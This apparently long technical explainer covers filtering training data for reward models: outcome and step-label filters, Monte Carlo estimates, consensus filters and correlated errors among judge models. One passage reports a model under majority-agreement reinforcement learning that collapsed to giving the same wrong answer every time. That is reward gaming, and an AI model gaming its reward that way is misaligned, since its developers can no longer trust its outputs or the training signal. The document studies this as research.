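The ThinkPRM result is a good reason to use step labels where they already exist, but the case is less clear for a developer who would have to pay for them. ThinkPRM's headline figure of 8,000 labels covers only the 1,000 critiques that passed the filter. The filter also needed labels for every solution whose critiques failed, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. If one solution in four had produced a critique that passed, a developer starting without labels would have had to buy about 32,000.

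Filtering on step labels also rejects a larger share of critiques of long solutions, because the judge must mark every step correctly. If a judge marks each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every mark right on 77% of five-step solutions but only 36% of twenty-step ones. The solutions in ThinkPRM's final set averaged 9.5 steps and ran to as many as 53, so critiques of long solutions can pass the filter, but a developer should compare solution lengths before and after filtering.

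In practice, a judge's errors aren't independent. The researchers noticed that a model is more likely to mark later steps as incorrect once it has marked one. It can also be unclear how to label a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. They avoid much of this by prompting the critic to stop at the first wrong step, and a filter can likewise compare marks only up to that point.

When step labels are scarce, a small set of critiques that agree with them may be more useful than a large set that agree only with the final answer. ThinkPRM, fine-tuned on 1,000 such critiques, outperformed a conventional process reward model trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. A developer with a limited budget could therefore label a few thousand varied solutions, balanced between right and wrong ones. Monte Carlo estimates can supply more step labels, though these are less reliable.

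Preferences between two answers to an open-ended request usually have no steps to label, so the developer has only a binary label, which a critique can easily match despite bad reasoning. Critic-RM's second stage is meant to compensate by having a model choose among the critiques, so the result depends on that model's judgement, which isn't checked against any label.

### When the text and the verdict disagree

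A critique can argue for one verdict and state another. For the train journey, a model might write:

> Answer B shows its working clearly and correctly arrives at 2 hours 15 minutes. Answer A gives no working. Verdict: A.

The outcome filter keeps the critique because its verdict matches the label, A. Training a generative reward model on such critiques leads it to produce verdicts that need not follow from its reasons.

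*Process Reward Models That Think* reproduces an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's critique of a geometry solution. The critique raises doubts about each of the last three steps and calls one of them "hand-wavy", but still accepts the solution with reservations. An outcome filter would have removed this critique because its verdict was wrong, but would have kept the same critique if the solution had been right.

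*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge from the company Atla. To build its training data, the researchers took labelled items from 16 public data sets and had a model write two critiques of each, one arguing for the correct verdict and one for an incorrect verdict. Because they chose each verdict before the model wrote the critique, the correct critiques all match their labels, and an outcome filter would remove none of them.

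But the text didn't always support the verdict it was supposed to argue for. The researchers found a mismatch in 0.8% of the critiques written for the correct verdict and 23.7% of those written for an incorrect one. The second rate is probably higher because the model had difficulty arguing against answers it could identify as right. The researchers prompted a language model to check whether each text matched its verdict, then removed the inconsistent critiques from the correct group.

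They left the incorrect group as it was. Selene Mini was trained on pairs of critiques to make the correct one more likely and the incorrect one less likely. In almost a quarter of the pairs, the critique that training discouraged may have contained good reasoning followed by the wrong verdict. Training on these pairs could teach the model to avoid some good reasoning or to avoid contradicting itself. The second effect seems to have been at least as strong, since the trained model's text and verdict disagreed in only about 0.1% of 3,000 test critiques. But we can't tell how much the consistency check contributed without the same figure for a model trained on unchecked critiques.

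A developer can build such a check by deleting the verdict from each critique and asking a second model which verdict the remaining text supports. If the answer differs from the original verdict, the developer discards the critique. This takes one more model call per critique. It would probably remove little data if mismatches are as rare as in Selene Mini's correct group, but critiques that a model writes without an assigned verdict may have a different mismatch rate, so it's worth measuring the rate on a sample first.

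The check also works on critiques that the outcome filter rejected. If a critique's text clearly supports A and the label is A, but the stated verdict is B, the developer could correct the verdict and keep the critique. In the earlier two-answer example, 5% of the sound critiques ended in the wrong letter, so this would recover 30 sound critiques for every 1,000 written.

A critique's text can support its verdict and still be false. The earlier critique about the train, which misread the departure time, would pass because its false reasons do support A.

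### Shares kept and gains measured

The three recipes differ in what they reveal about their filters.

| Recipe | Reference | Share kept | Evidence on the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-RM | Preference between two answers | Share of pairs not stated; then two critiques per answer, from ten | Lower accuracy without the pair filter, shown in a chart |
| ThinkPRM | Human mark on every step | Size of the original pool not stated; 65,000 kept, against 128,000 with an outcome filter | Better than the outcome filter, shown in a chart; no unfiltered control |
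| Selene Mini | Agreement between a critique's text and its assigned verdict | About 99% of critiques for the correct verdict | 0.1% mismatch after training, with no figure for training without the check |

Readers could use the missing retention rates to estimate the quality of the data. With accurate two-way labels, the share of readable critiques that pass is the judge's accuracy, A, so the earlier formula 2 − 1/A gives a rough estimate of the share of passing critiques that are sound. This works only if the developer counts the critiques lost at each stage separately. A filter that drops 40% of critiques for being unreadable or too long produces very different data from one that drops 40% for wrong verdicts.

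## Filtering against Monte Carlo estimates

A developer who knows the final answers but can't afford human step labels can use Monte Carlo estimates, which are the success rates of continuations sampled from each step. The developer can train on these estimates directly or combine them with a second source, usually a judge, in a consensus filter. The estimates are poor labels on their own, and their errors explain both what the filter removes and what it misses.

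### From continuations to a label

Take the train from the earlier example, which leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 16:35. Suppose it then waits 20 minutes and makes the return journey in the same time. When does it get back? The outward journey takes 1 hour 45 minutes, so the answer is 18:40. A model writes this solution:

1. The outward journey lasts 2 hours 15 minutes.
2. The train sets off again at 16:55.
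3. Adding 2 hours 15 minutes gives 19:10.

The developer gives the question and step 1 to a completion model, which is the language model that writes the continuations, and samples eight endings. A script counts how many of them reach 18:40. The developer then does the same after step 2 and after step 3. The results might look like this:

| Text given to the completion model | Continuations that reach 18:40 | Soft label | Hard label |
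|---|---|---|---|
| Question and step 1 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct |
| Question and steps 1–2 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct |
| Question and steps 1–3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

The soft label is the estimate itself. The hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds and "wrong" if none does. The first step labeled "wrong" is treated as the first error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, delete every step after it, because the validity of later steps no longer matters once a solution has gone wrong.

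Here the hard labels put the first error at step 3, but step 3 adds up correctly and the mistake is in step 1. Step 1 is labeled correct because in three of the continuations from it, the completion model recalculated the journey time and got the right answer anyway.

### Recovery and failure

Monte Carlo labels can also be wrong in the opposite way, when the completion model fails after a correct step. This is common on difficult problems. If the model has only a 10% chance of reaching the answer from a correct step, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step's hard label will be "wrong".

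Sampling more continuations reduces this error but makes wrong steps more likely to pass as correct. With 64 continuations, the correct step above would get the wrong label only 0.1% of the time. But if a step is wrong and each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from it, the step passes as correct 57% of the time with eight continuations and 99.9% with 64.

No cut-off on a Monte Carlo estimate can separate two steps with the same chance of success. Zhang and colleagues explain that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a Monte Carlo estimate predicts whether the solution will succeed from there. That prediction depends on both the step and the completion model.

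*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the 3,400 human-marked solutions in ProcessBench to measure two faults in Monte Carlo labels: placing a solution's error too early and placing it too late. It tested four completion models with eight continuations per step. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions the completion model seldom solved. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a strong mathematics model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solved. With a weaker Llama model, the late labels were spread more evenly. A stronger completion model therefore fails less often after correct steps but recovers more often from wrong ones.

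This may be why larger completion models don't give clearly better labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven models with human step labels and found accuracies from 61% to 67%. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the number of successful continuations as a binomial count and concludes that "correct" labels are least reliable when few continuations succeed. In the train example, step 2 keeps its label because a single continuation succeeded. A developer could prefer solutions whose "correct" steps have high estimates, but this would favour easy questions.

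### The Qwen experiment

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, reported an experiment that compared Monte Carlo labels, a judge's labels and the labels on which both agreed. They started from 860,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. For one training set, they labelled the steps by Monte Carlo estimate, with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as the completion model. For another, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge every step of the same solutions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each set. These reward models output only scores, so the filter here selects step labels, and the judge's written reasons are not used in training.

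The table shows F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The human labels come from PRM800K.

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
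|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| 72B judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data, but the human-labeled set also had different problems and solutions. The Monte Carlo and judge sets differed only in their labels. Monte Carlo labels did better than judge labels on school problems and much worse on olympiad problems.

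The two accuracies behind each F1 score show how the models' mistakes differ. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions and found 12.7% of the errors, while the model trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1% and found 24.7%. One would expect this if Monte Carlo labels often mark correct steps in hard problems as wrong, while the judge mostly errs by overlooking mistakes.

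More Monte Carlo data doesn't seem to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues infer that it would, because a model trained on their 860,000 solutions did better than one trained on an older public set of 440,000, which scored 28.9. But the two sets differ in more than size. In a preliminary run, they labelled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 questions, at least 3 million in total. The model trained on these scored 40.2, almost the same as the one trained on 860,000.

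The consensus set includes only solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. This was about 40% of the solutions, or some 344,000. The model trained on them did significantly better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, but only about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The paper shows the scores for the consensus set in a chart.

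The consensus filter is a clear improvement for a developer who has only Monte Carlo labels. The case for it is weaker if the developer already has a good judge, because the filter saved training data without improving accuracy, and Monte Carlo labelling takes a lot of compute. At eight continuations per step, labelling all 860,000 solutions would take about 69 million continuations if they averaged ten steps each, while the judge would need only one checking run per solution.

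Equal accuracy from 40% of the data might still mean that the kept labels are better. Testing this would require training on a random 40% of the judge's labels, which the comparison doesn't include. If training on the random set gave the same accuracy as training on the full set, the filter would have added nothing.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the threshold

Zhang and colleagues ran the filter again on 3 million solutions with eight continuations per step and kept about 1.5 million. This time they compared hard and soft labels. Before filtering, the two performed about equally, and in the preliminary run both scored 40.2. Filtering improved results with both, but hard labels then did substantially better than soft ones.

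One of their explanations is that correctness should be binary, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step trains the model toward the wrong target. They also note that eight continuations give only a rough estimate. For a step with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points.

Another possible reason is that the filter compares only the location of the first error, which depends on the hard labels. It therefore removes many errors in the hard labels but leaves the soft labels unchanged. For example, if the judge and the hard labels both mark a step as correct when it had one success in eight, the solution passes, but the step's soft label is still 0.125. A model trained on soft labels then learns that the step is almost certainly wrong.

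They also varied the threshold for a hard label on the 3 million solutions, from one successful continuation in eight to seven in eight. Results got worse as the threshold rose, and the best rule was to mark a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. A higher threshold catches more wrong steps from which the model sometimes recovers, but it also rejects more correct steps in hard problems. The second effect apparently outweighed the first in this data. The best threshold may differ for another completion model or mix of problems.

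### GenPRM: measuring progress instead of success

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) applies the filter to critiques. GenPRM is a generative process reward model that writes an analysis of each step, writes and runs a short Python program to check it, and then gives a verdict.

They observed, as Zhang and colleagues had, that many steps with an estimate above zero are wrong. Their remedy is to ask how much a step changes the chance of success. They call this relative progress estimation:

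P = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before the step)

A step counts as correct if P, the success rate after the step divided by the rate before it, is at least 0.8. For the first step, the rate before it is the share of complete solutions to the question that reach the right answer. Suppose the completion model answers the return-journey question correctly 90% of the time. Step 1 lowers this to 37.5%, so P is 0.42 and the step is correctly labelled wrong. On a hard problem, a step that lowers the success rate from 10% to 9% has a P of 0.9 and counts as correct. The ratio therefore adjusts for difficulty, which a fixed threshold on the success rate can't do.

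But the rule allows slow decline. Five steps in a row with a P of 0.8 would all pass, although together they cut the chance of success by two thirds.

A ratio of two estimates is also noisier than either one, so GenPRM needs many more than eight continuations per step. It uses 128 if the model solves the question less than 10% of the time, 64 if it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and 32 above 90%. At 64 per step, a ten-step solution takes 640 continuations.

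Even this leaves considerable noise on the hardest problems. A correct step that doesn't change the success rate has a true P of 1. If that rate is 50% and the developer samples 64 continuations each before and after the step, the estimated P will fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in ten. If the rate is 5%, this will happen about one time in three, even with 128 continuations each.

The critiques come from QwQ-32B, which ends each one with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Zhao and colleagues compared its verdicts with the labels from relative progress and discarded the whole solution if any step didn't match. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 solutions, all to problems from the MATH training set.

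Filtering against Monte Carlo estimates resembles the outcome filter in ThinkPRM, but it uses fallible estimates instead of human step labels, so it can reject a good critique because one estimate was wrong.

The table shows how the rule for a correct step affected the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM on ProcessBench. The last column averages the scores from eight critiques of each step.

| Rule for a correct step | F1, one critique | F1, eight critiques |
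|---|---|---|
| At least one continuation succeeds | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| P at least 0.5 | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| P at least 0.8 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| P at least 1.0 | 72.3 | 79.0 |

The best ratio gained only 2 points, and some of that may be luck, because Zhao and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test set. The pattern across benchmarks does fit the idea that the ratio mainly catches recoveries. With one critique, F1 rose from 72.9 to 78.7 on GSM8K, where recovery should be easiest, and fell from 73.2 to 72.2 on OlympiadBench.

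The written reasoning mattered much more. A model trained on the same data to answer only "Yes" or "No" for each step scored 60.0. With eight critiques, training on the written analysis alone gave 78.8, and training on the code alone gave 69.6. The full version, which used both, reached 80.5. None of these comparisons removes the filter, so they don't show how much GenPRM gained from discarding half of its data.

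The closest comparison that uses human labels is *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four critiques for each case in PRM800K, and those whose verdict matched the human label were kept. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 289,000 critiques scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, averaging ten critiques per step. Further training on pairs of critiques, one matching the human label and one not, raised the score to 70.4.

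GenPRM's higher score doesn't mean that Monte Carlo estimates are a better reference than people, because the two projects fine-tuned different base models and their critiques came from very different models. Llama-3.3-70B scores 57.4 on ProcessBench, while the conference version of the GenPRM paper (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists QwQ-32B at 83.7.

### What agreement certifies

A consensus filter uses Monte Carlo estimates only to decide which solutions to keep, and it doesn't change the judge's labels. In GenPRM, for example, relative progress can cause a critique by QwQ to be removed but can't change its verdict. The filter helps to the extent that the judge is right more often on the solutions kept than on those removed.

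That depends on how the errors of the two sources overlap. Suppose 500 of 1,000 eight-step solutions contain an error, and the two sources have the rates below. The rates are invented, but the judge's are close to those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on OlympiadBench, where it accepts 92.6% of correct solutions and finds 38.7% of errors.

| | Judge | Monte Carlo labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution: accepted | 90% | 60% |
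| Flawed solution: right step found | 40% | 40% |
| Flawed solution: accepted | 40% | 30% |
| Flawed solution: wrong step named | 20% | 30% |

The judge alone is correct on about 65% of the solutions, and the Monte Carlo labels are correct on about 50%. If their errors are independent, the filter keeps about 417 solutions, or 42%, and raises label precision to 84%.

Agreement is more reliable when both sources mark the same step as wrong than when both find no error. Both find no error in 330 solutions, but 60 of these are flawed, so they are right 82% of the time. They mark the same step as wrong in about 87 solutions and are right 92% of the time, because two mistaken sources seldom pick the same step out of eight.

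Independence matters most for solutions that both sources accept. If the judge overlooked every error that the Monte Carlo labels missed, 150 flawed solutions would pass instead of 60, and only 64% of the accepted solutions would be correct.

The filter could remove more or fewer bad labels than independence predicts. A completion model often recovers from a mistake because the mistake is easy to spot, and a judge should spot it too, so the filter would remove more. But some mistakes don't affect the final answer, like the sign error in the earlier problem that asked for |x|. Continuations from such a step succeed without any correction, and a judge may accept a plausible solution with the right answer, so the filter would remove fewer.

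The Qwen results suggest that the filter removes many of these cases. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct answer and a wrong step. A model trained on the older public set of Monte Carlo labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four parts of the test. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues released, trained on consensus-filtered data, found it in 53.9%.

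Agreement with the Monte Carlo estimate is weak evidence that a critique's reasons are correct, because the continuations are generated from the solution alone. The same is true of agreement with a second judge that never sees the critique.

Ding and colleagues object that filtering with a judge is essentially distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They argue that only large models are good judges, so most of the skill comes from the judge. GenPRM's results are consistent with this. Its 7-billion-parameter version scores 75.2 with one critique, and its 32-billion-parameter version scores 82.6 with eight, just below QwQ's 83.7.

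The released Qwen model is a counterexample, scoring 73.5 on ProcessBench while its judge scores 61.2. A model can exceed its judge if the filter removes enough of the judge's mistakes, as in the calculation above. In the smaller experiment, however, the filtered labels had no advantage over the judge's labels, perhaps because losing 60% of the data cancelled the gain in precision.

The released model probably also benefited from more data, but published figures for how much it used differ. Zhao et al. list about 344,000 samples (40% of 860,000), while Ding et al. and Xie et al. list 1.5 million. The difference matters when citing the model as evidence for data efficiency.

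### Repairing labels instead of discarding solutions

In later work, Ding and colleagues try to improve Monte Carlo labels without using a judge or discarding half of the solutions. They keep questions that the completion model often solves, since its labels are more reliable there, and use its correct solutions to those questions as positive examples without checking each step. They sample continuations only for solutions with a wrong final answer.

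They then soften the labels just before the apparent error, because Monte Carlo labels often place errors slightly too late. They replace the hard labels of up to two preceding steps with the success rate after each step divided by the success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. In the return-journey example, with a success rate of 90% on the question, the label falls from 1 to 0.42 for step 1 and from 1 to 0.14 for step 2. The developer still doesn't know exactly where the error is, but no longer trains the model to accept step 1 with full confidence.

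With 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this approach scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as with human labels. With 197,000 samples from three models, it scored 59.1. That is a good result for a developer without a strong judge, and Ding and colleagues estimate that the approach uses 6% of the inference compute of standard Monte Carlo labelling. But 59.1 is 14 points below the released Qwen model's score, and on OlympiadBench the approach scored 45.9 to Qwen's 67.5. A strong judge seems to provide information about hard problems that cleaning the estimates can't recover.

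Xie and colleagues keep the judge but use it more narrowly, to check whether each continuation that reached the correct answer explicitly corrected the step under test. A continuation that did so counts as a failure for that step. In the example, all three successful continuations after step 1 recalculated the journey time, so the success count falls from three to zero and the first error is correctly placed at step 1. A consensus filter would have discarded this solution if the judge had correctly named step 1.

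Filtering raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct served as both completion model and judge, and to 71.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The filtered labels were still noisy, but using them raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3 when training on the same 128,000 solutions.

This correction doesn't help with correct steps after which every continuation failed, since there are no successes to inspect. To handle those steps, Xie and colleagues use the reward model to score its own training data during training, replace any label that differs from the score by more than a set amount, and train again. Three rounds raised F1 to 57.4. The procedure assumes that a strong disagreement usually means a bad label, and it could reinforce the model's mistakes if the starting labels were worse.

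These repairs are most attractive for long solutions, because filtering on every step tends to remove them. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the consensus filter made the mix of solution lengths in the training set differ from that in the test set, which hurt generative process reward models in particular when the data covered several subject areas. The paper tested relaxing the filter and correcting the labels as remedies.

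Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, instead required more agreement. They combined PRM800K with an older Monte Carlo data set, Math-Shepherd, and kept only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. They trained on 400,000 examples from each of the three sets, which removes the difference in size that complicates the Qwen experiment. The model trained on the filtered set was the best at choosing among sampled solutions.

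Even so, the filter may not have caused the improvement. The two original sets contain 800,000 and 445,000 samples, and the filtered set contains about 1.2 million, so the filter seems to have removed very little. The improvement could equally come from new labels or from combining two different collections of problems.

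## Filtering by agreement among judges

Without known answers or human labels, a developer can check a critique's verdict only against another verdict. When the two agree, the developer trains on a critique that gave that verdict.

The extra verdicts can come from repeated samples of one judge or from several different models. The developer can require a majority or unanimity, and can require agreement only on the verdict or also on where the error is. The right choice depends largely on how often the judges make the same mistakes, because a consensus filter keeps every mistake they share.

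### What shared errors do

The earlier calculation for two judges with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85 assumed independent errors, so both were wrong on only 3% of items. If both judges prefer long, confident answers, they might both be wrong on 10% of items, even with the same individual accuracies. They would then agree on 85% of items instead of 71%, but when they agree, they would be right only 88% of the time instead of 96%.

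| Both judges wrong | Judges agree | Label precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 3% (independent errors) | 71% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 15% | 95% | 84% |

In the last row, the weaker judge repeats every error of the better one, and the filter's precision is slightly below the 85% that the better judge achieves alone. Precision falls below 85% when the judges share errors on more than about 14% of items.

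For two-way verdicts, label precision follows from the accuracies p and q and the agreement rate g:

1/2 + (p + q − 1) / (2g)

This formula holds whether or not the judges are independent. If the judges' accuracies are fixed and average better than chance, more agreement always means lower precision. But the agreement rate alone is a poor guide to precision, since two independent judges with accuracies of 0.92 would also agree on 85% of items and be right on 99% of those. A developer can estimate p and q from a few hundred labelled items and measure g on the unlabelled pool, provided the two sets are similar.

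### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

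Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers adjusted for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using judges from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, and replacing weak judges with strong ones may increase the overlap in the errors that remain.

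A more recent test found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These figures matter for a developer who asks judges to locate an error. Suppose the two judges are again wrong together on 10% of items, but each now names the first wrong step. If their wrong answers match 42% of the time, the filter keeps 79% of items, and the judges are right on 95% of those, compared with 88% for two-way verdicts. If their wrong answers matched only 13% of the time, they would be right on 98% of the items kept. Requiring agreement on the location helps, but less than it would if wrong answers were random. The example also assumes that judges locate errors as accurately as they give verdicts, but locating an error is harder.

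Studies of models working as judges also find substantial overlap in their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten openly available judges. It converts this into an effective number of judges, the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally noisy. For n judges with average correlation ρ, this is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which gives 3.5 here. Adding more judges at that correlation would keep the effective number below 1/ρ, or about 4.9. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

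*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Their majority vote was little or no better than the best single judge. The test items came from ChaosNLI, a collection of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, chosen partly because people disagree about them. The judges' votes could overlap less on clearer items.

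A consensus filter can still be useful when the effective number is low. With a correlation of 0.206, the two judges in the example would agree on 77% of items and be right on 92% of those, about half the error rate of the better judge alone. A filter may also be useful when a majority vote does worse than the best single model, because it can discard the questions on which the models are split, while a vote must answer every question. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

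The choice of judges can matter more than their number. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sampled five answers per question from each model in a pair and compared every answer from one with every answer from the other. It measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one answer was wrong. For four pairs of models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. If the two judges in the example had these shares, label precision would be 99% at the lowest share and 87% at the highest. A developer with a small labelled sample can therefore test several pairs and choose the one with the lowest share.

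### Repeated samples of one judge

The simplest way to get extra verdicts is to sample the same judge again. Voting over these samples removes the judge's occasional mistakes but keeps its consistent ones. If the judge marks a step correctly 70% of the time, more than half of sixteen samples will be correct 93% of the time. If it marks a step correctly only 30% of the time, that figure falls to 3%.

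The ScalePRM researchers used this method to train process reward models without known answers. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems, and had Qwen3-32B check every solution sixteen times. Each check marked every step as correct or incorrect, with a written reason, and ended with a verdict on the whole solution.

They then selected one check per solution in one of two ways. Outcome-level voting takes the majority of the sixteen final verdicts and picks a random check with that verdict. Step-level voting takes the majority mark on each step and picks a random check whose marks match the majority on every step. For example, if the majority marks on a three-step solution are correct, incorrect and incorrect, only a check with exactly those marks qualifies.

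This filter discarded fifteen of every sixteen critiques but kept about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions. A step received a label whether the vote was nine to seven or unanimous. The consensus filter in the Qwen experiment, by contrast, discarded about 60% of the solutions.

The researchers compared both kinds of voting against a single check and against reference-guided checking, in which the judge sees the correct final answer. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench for reward models trained with and without written reasons.

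| Source of the training checks | Marks only | Marks with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Outcome-level voting | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Step-level voting | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Reference-guided | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on steps beat reference-guided checking on all four parts of the test for both versions, although the average lead was only 1.1 points for the version without reasons. The researchers explain that a judge who knows the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. That is plausible, but voting also had the advantage of sixteen checks per solution, while reference-guided checking apparently used one. A fairer test would vote over sixteen reference-guided checks, or discard the checks whose final verdict contradicts the known answer before voting. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer who has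 the answers should ignore them.

The researchers also marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. Step-level voting agreed with them on 89% of steps, while a single check agreed on 76%. If the judge's errors had been independent, a vote over sixteen samples would have been right on about 98% of steps. Much of the 11% disagreement probably comes from mistakes the judge repeats, though some may be from the researchers' own.

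The method works even when the judge is the same size as the reward model it trains. When both had 14 billion parameters, step-level voting scored 65.1, compared with 61.8 for a single check.

Agreement became less reliable when the researchers used it directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. They rewarded a model for solutions that matched the majority answer among its own sixteen attempts. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but after 150 training steps performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A reward model trained on the voted labels was more stable in the same role. Unlike a model in training, a fixed judge can't change its verdicts to increase agreement.

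### Agreement between different models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared the errors of repeated samples from one model with those of different models. The average error correlation was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from four different families. Most of the reduction therefore came from using different models, even within one family. The same-family models were less correlated than the cross-family ones on three of the five tests, which is another reason to measure overlap rather than infer it from the models' names.

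The paper also compares agreement and correct labels as filters for training data, which here consists of solutions to problems rather than critiques. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and Liu kept up to two per problem whose final answer matched a reference. The reference was the correct answer, the consensus of three other models, or the majority answer among the model's own samples. Liu then fine-tuned the model on each resulting set and repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

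| Reference for keeping a solution | MATH-500, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH-500, 7B model | GSM8K, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Consensus of other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Correct answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, agreement with other models gave the smaller model most of the improvement that correct answers gave, and three times the improvement that its own majority answer gave. The larger model gained no more from agreement with other models than from its own majority answer. Liu's explanation is that a stronger model's own samples are already reliable enough to serve as a reference.

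Each entry comes from only one training run, and some differences look like noise. On GSM8K, for instance, the larger model gained 4 points more from the consensus of other models than from correct answers, even though consensus is at best an imperfect substitute for them. A 3-point difference between two filters could easily be noise too.

The other models also differed from the smaller model in ability. Two of the three were mathematics models with 7 billion parameters, so their consensus may have been a better reference simply because they were better at mathematics. That would also explain why the advantage disappeared when the model being trained also had 7 billion parameters. Separating the two explanations would require comparing references that are equally accurate but make different errors.

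In Liu's design, the other models on the panel solve each problem without seeing the solution under review, so a persuasive mistake in it can't mislead them. A developer could filter critiques by comparing each critique's verdict on a solution with whether the solution's answer matches the panel's. This only works for tasks with short answers, where a program can tell whether two answers match.

### Majority or unanimity

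Shared errors also reduce the benefit of requiring more judges to agree. Liu models these errors by giving each problem its own difficulty, which affects every judge, so many judges fail together on hard problems. The table applies this model to judges that each give the right two-way verdict on 80% of items. It shows the share of items on which the judges are unanimous, then their label precision on those items.

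| Judges who must agree | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% kept, 94% right | 83% kept, 86% right |
| 3 | 52% kept, 98% right | 75% kept, 89% right |
| 4 | 41% kept, almost 100% right | 69% kept, 91% right |

When the judges' errors are correlated, adding a third and fourth judge improves precision by about 5 points but discards 14% of the items. Agreement among all four is still less precise than agreement between two independent judges.

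Liu also measured the effect of stricter agreement on real problems, using a panel of four models, each from a different family. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, covers the problems on which exactly three models agreed. MMLU-Pro is a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

| Test | Accuracy of the most common answer, all problems | All four agree | Exactly three agree |
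|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85% of problems, 99.5% right | 9% of problems, 89% right |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53% of problems, 92.5% right | 18% of problems, 78% right |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13% of problems, 76.9% right | 18% of problems, 64% right |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48% of problems, 70.2% right | 30% of problems, 33% right |

On MATH-500, accepting three votes out of four adds many correct answers and lowers accuracy on the kept problems only from 99.5% to 98.5%. On MMLU-Pro, most of the added answers would be wrong. To choose between the two rules, a developer could label a sample of the items that got exactly three votes and keep the rest of those items only if the sample is accurate enough.

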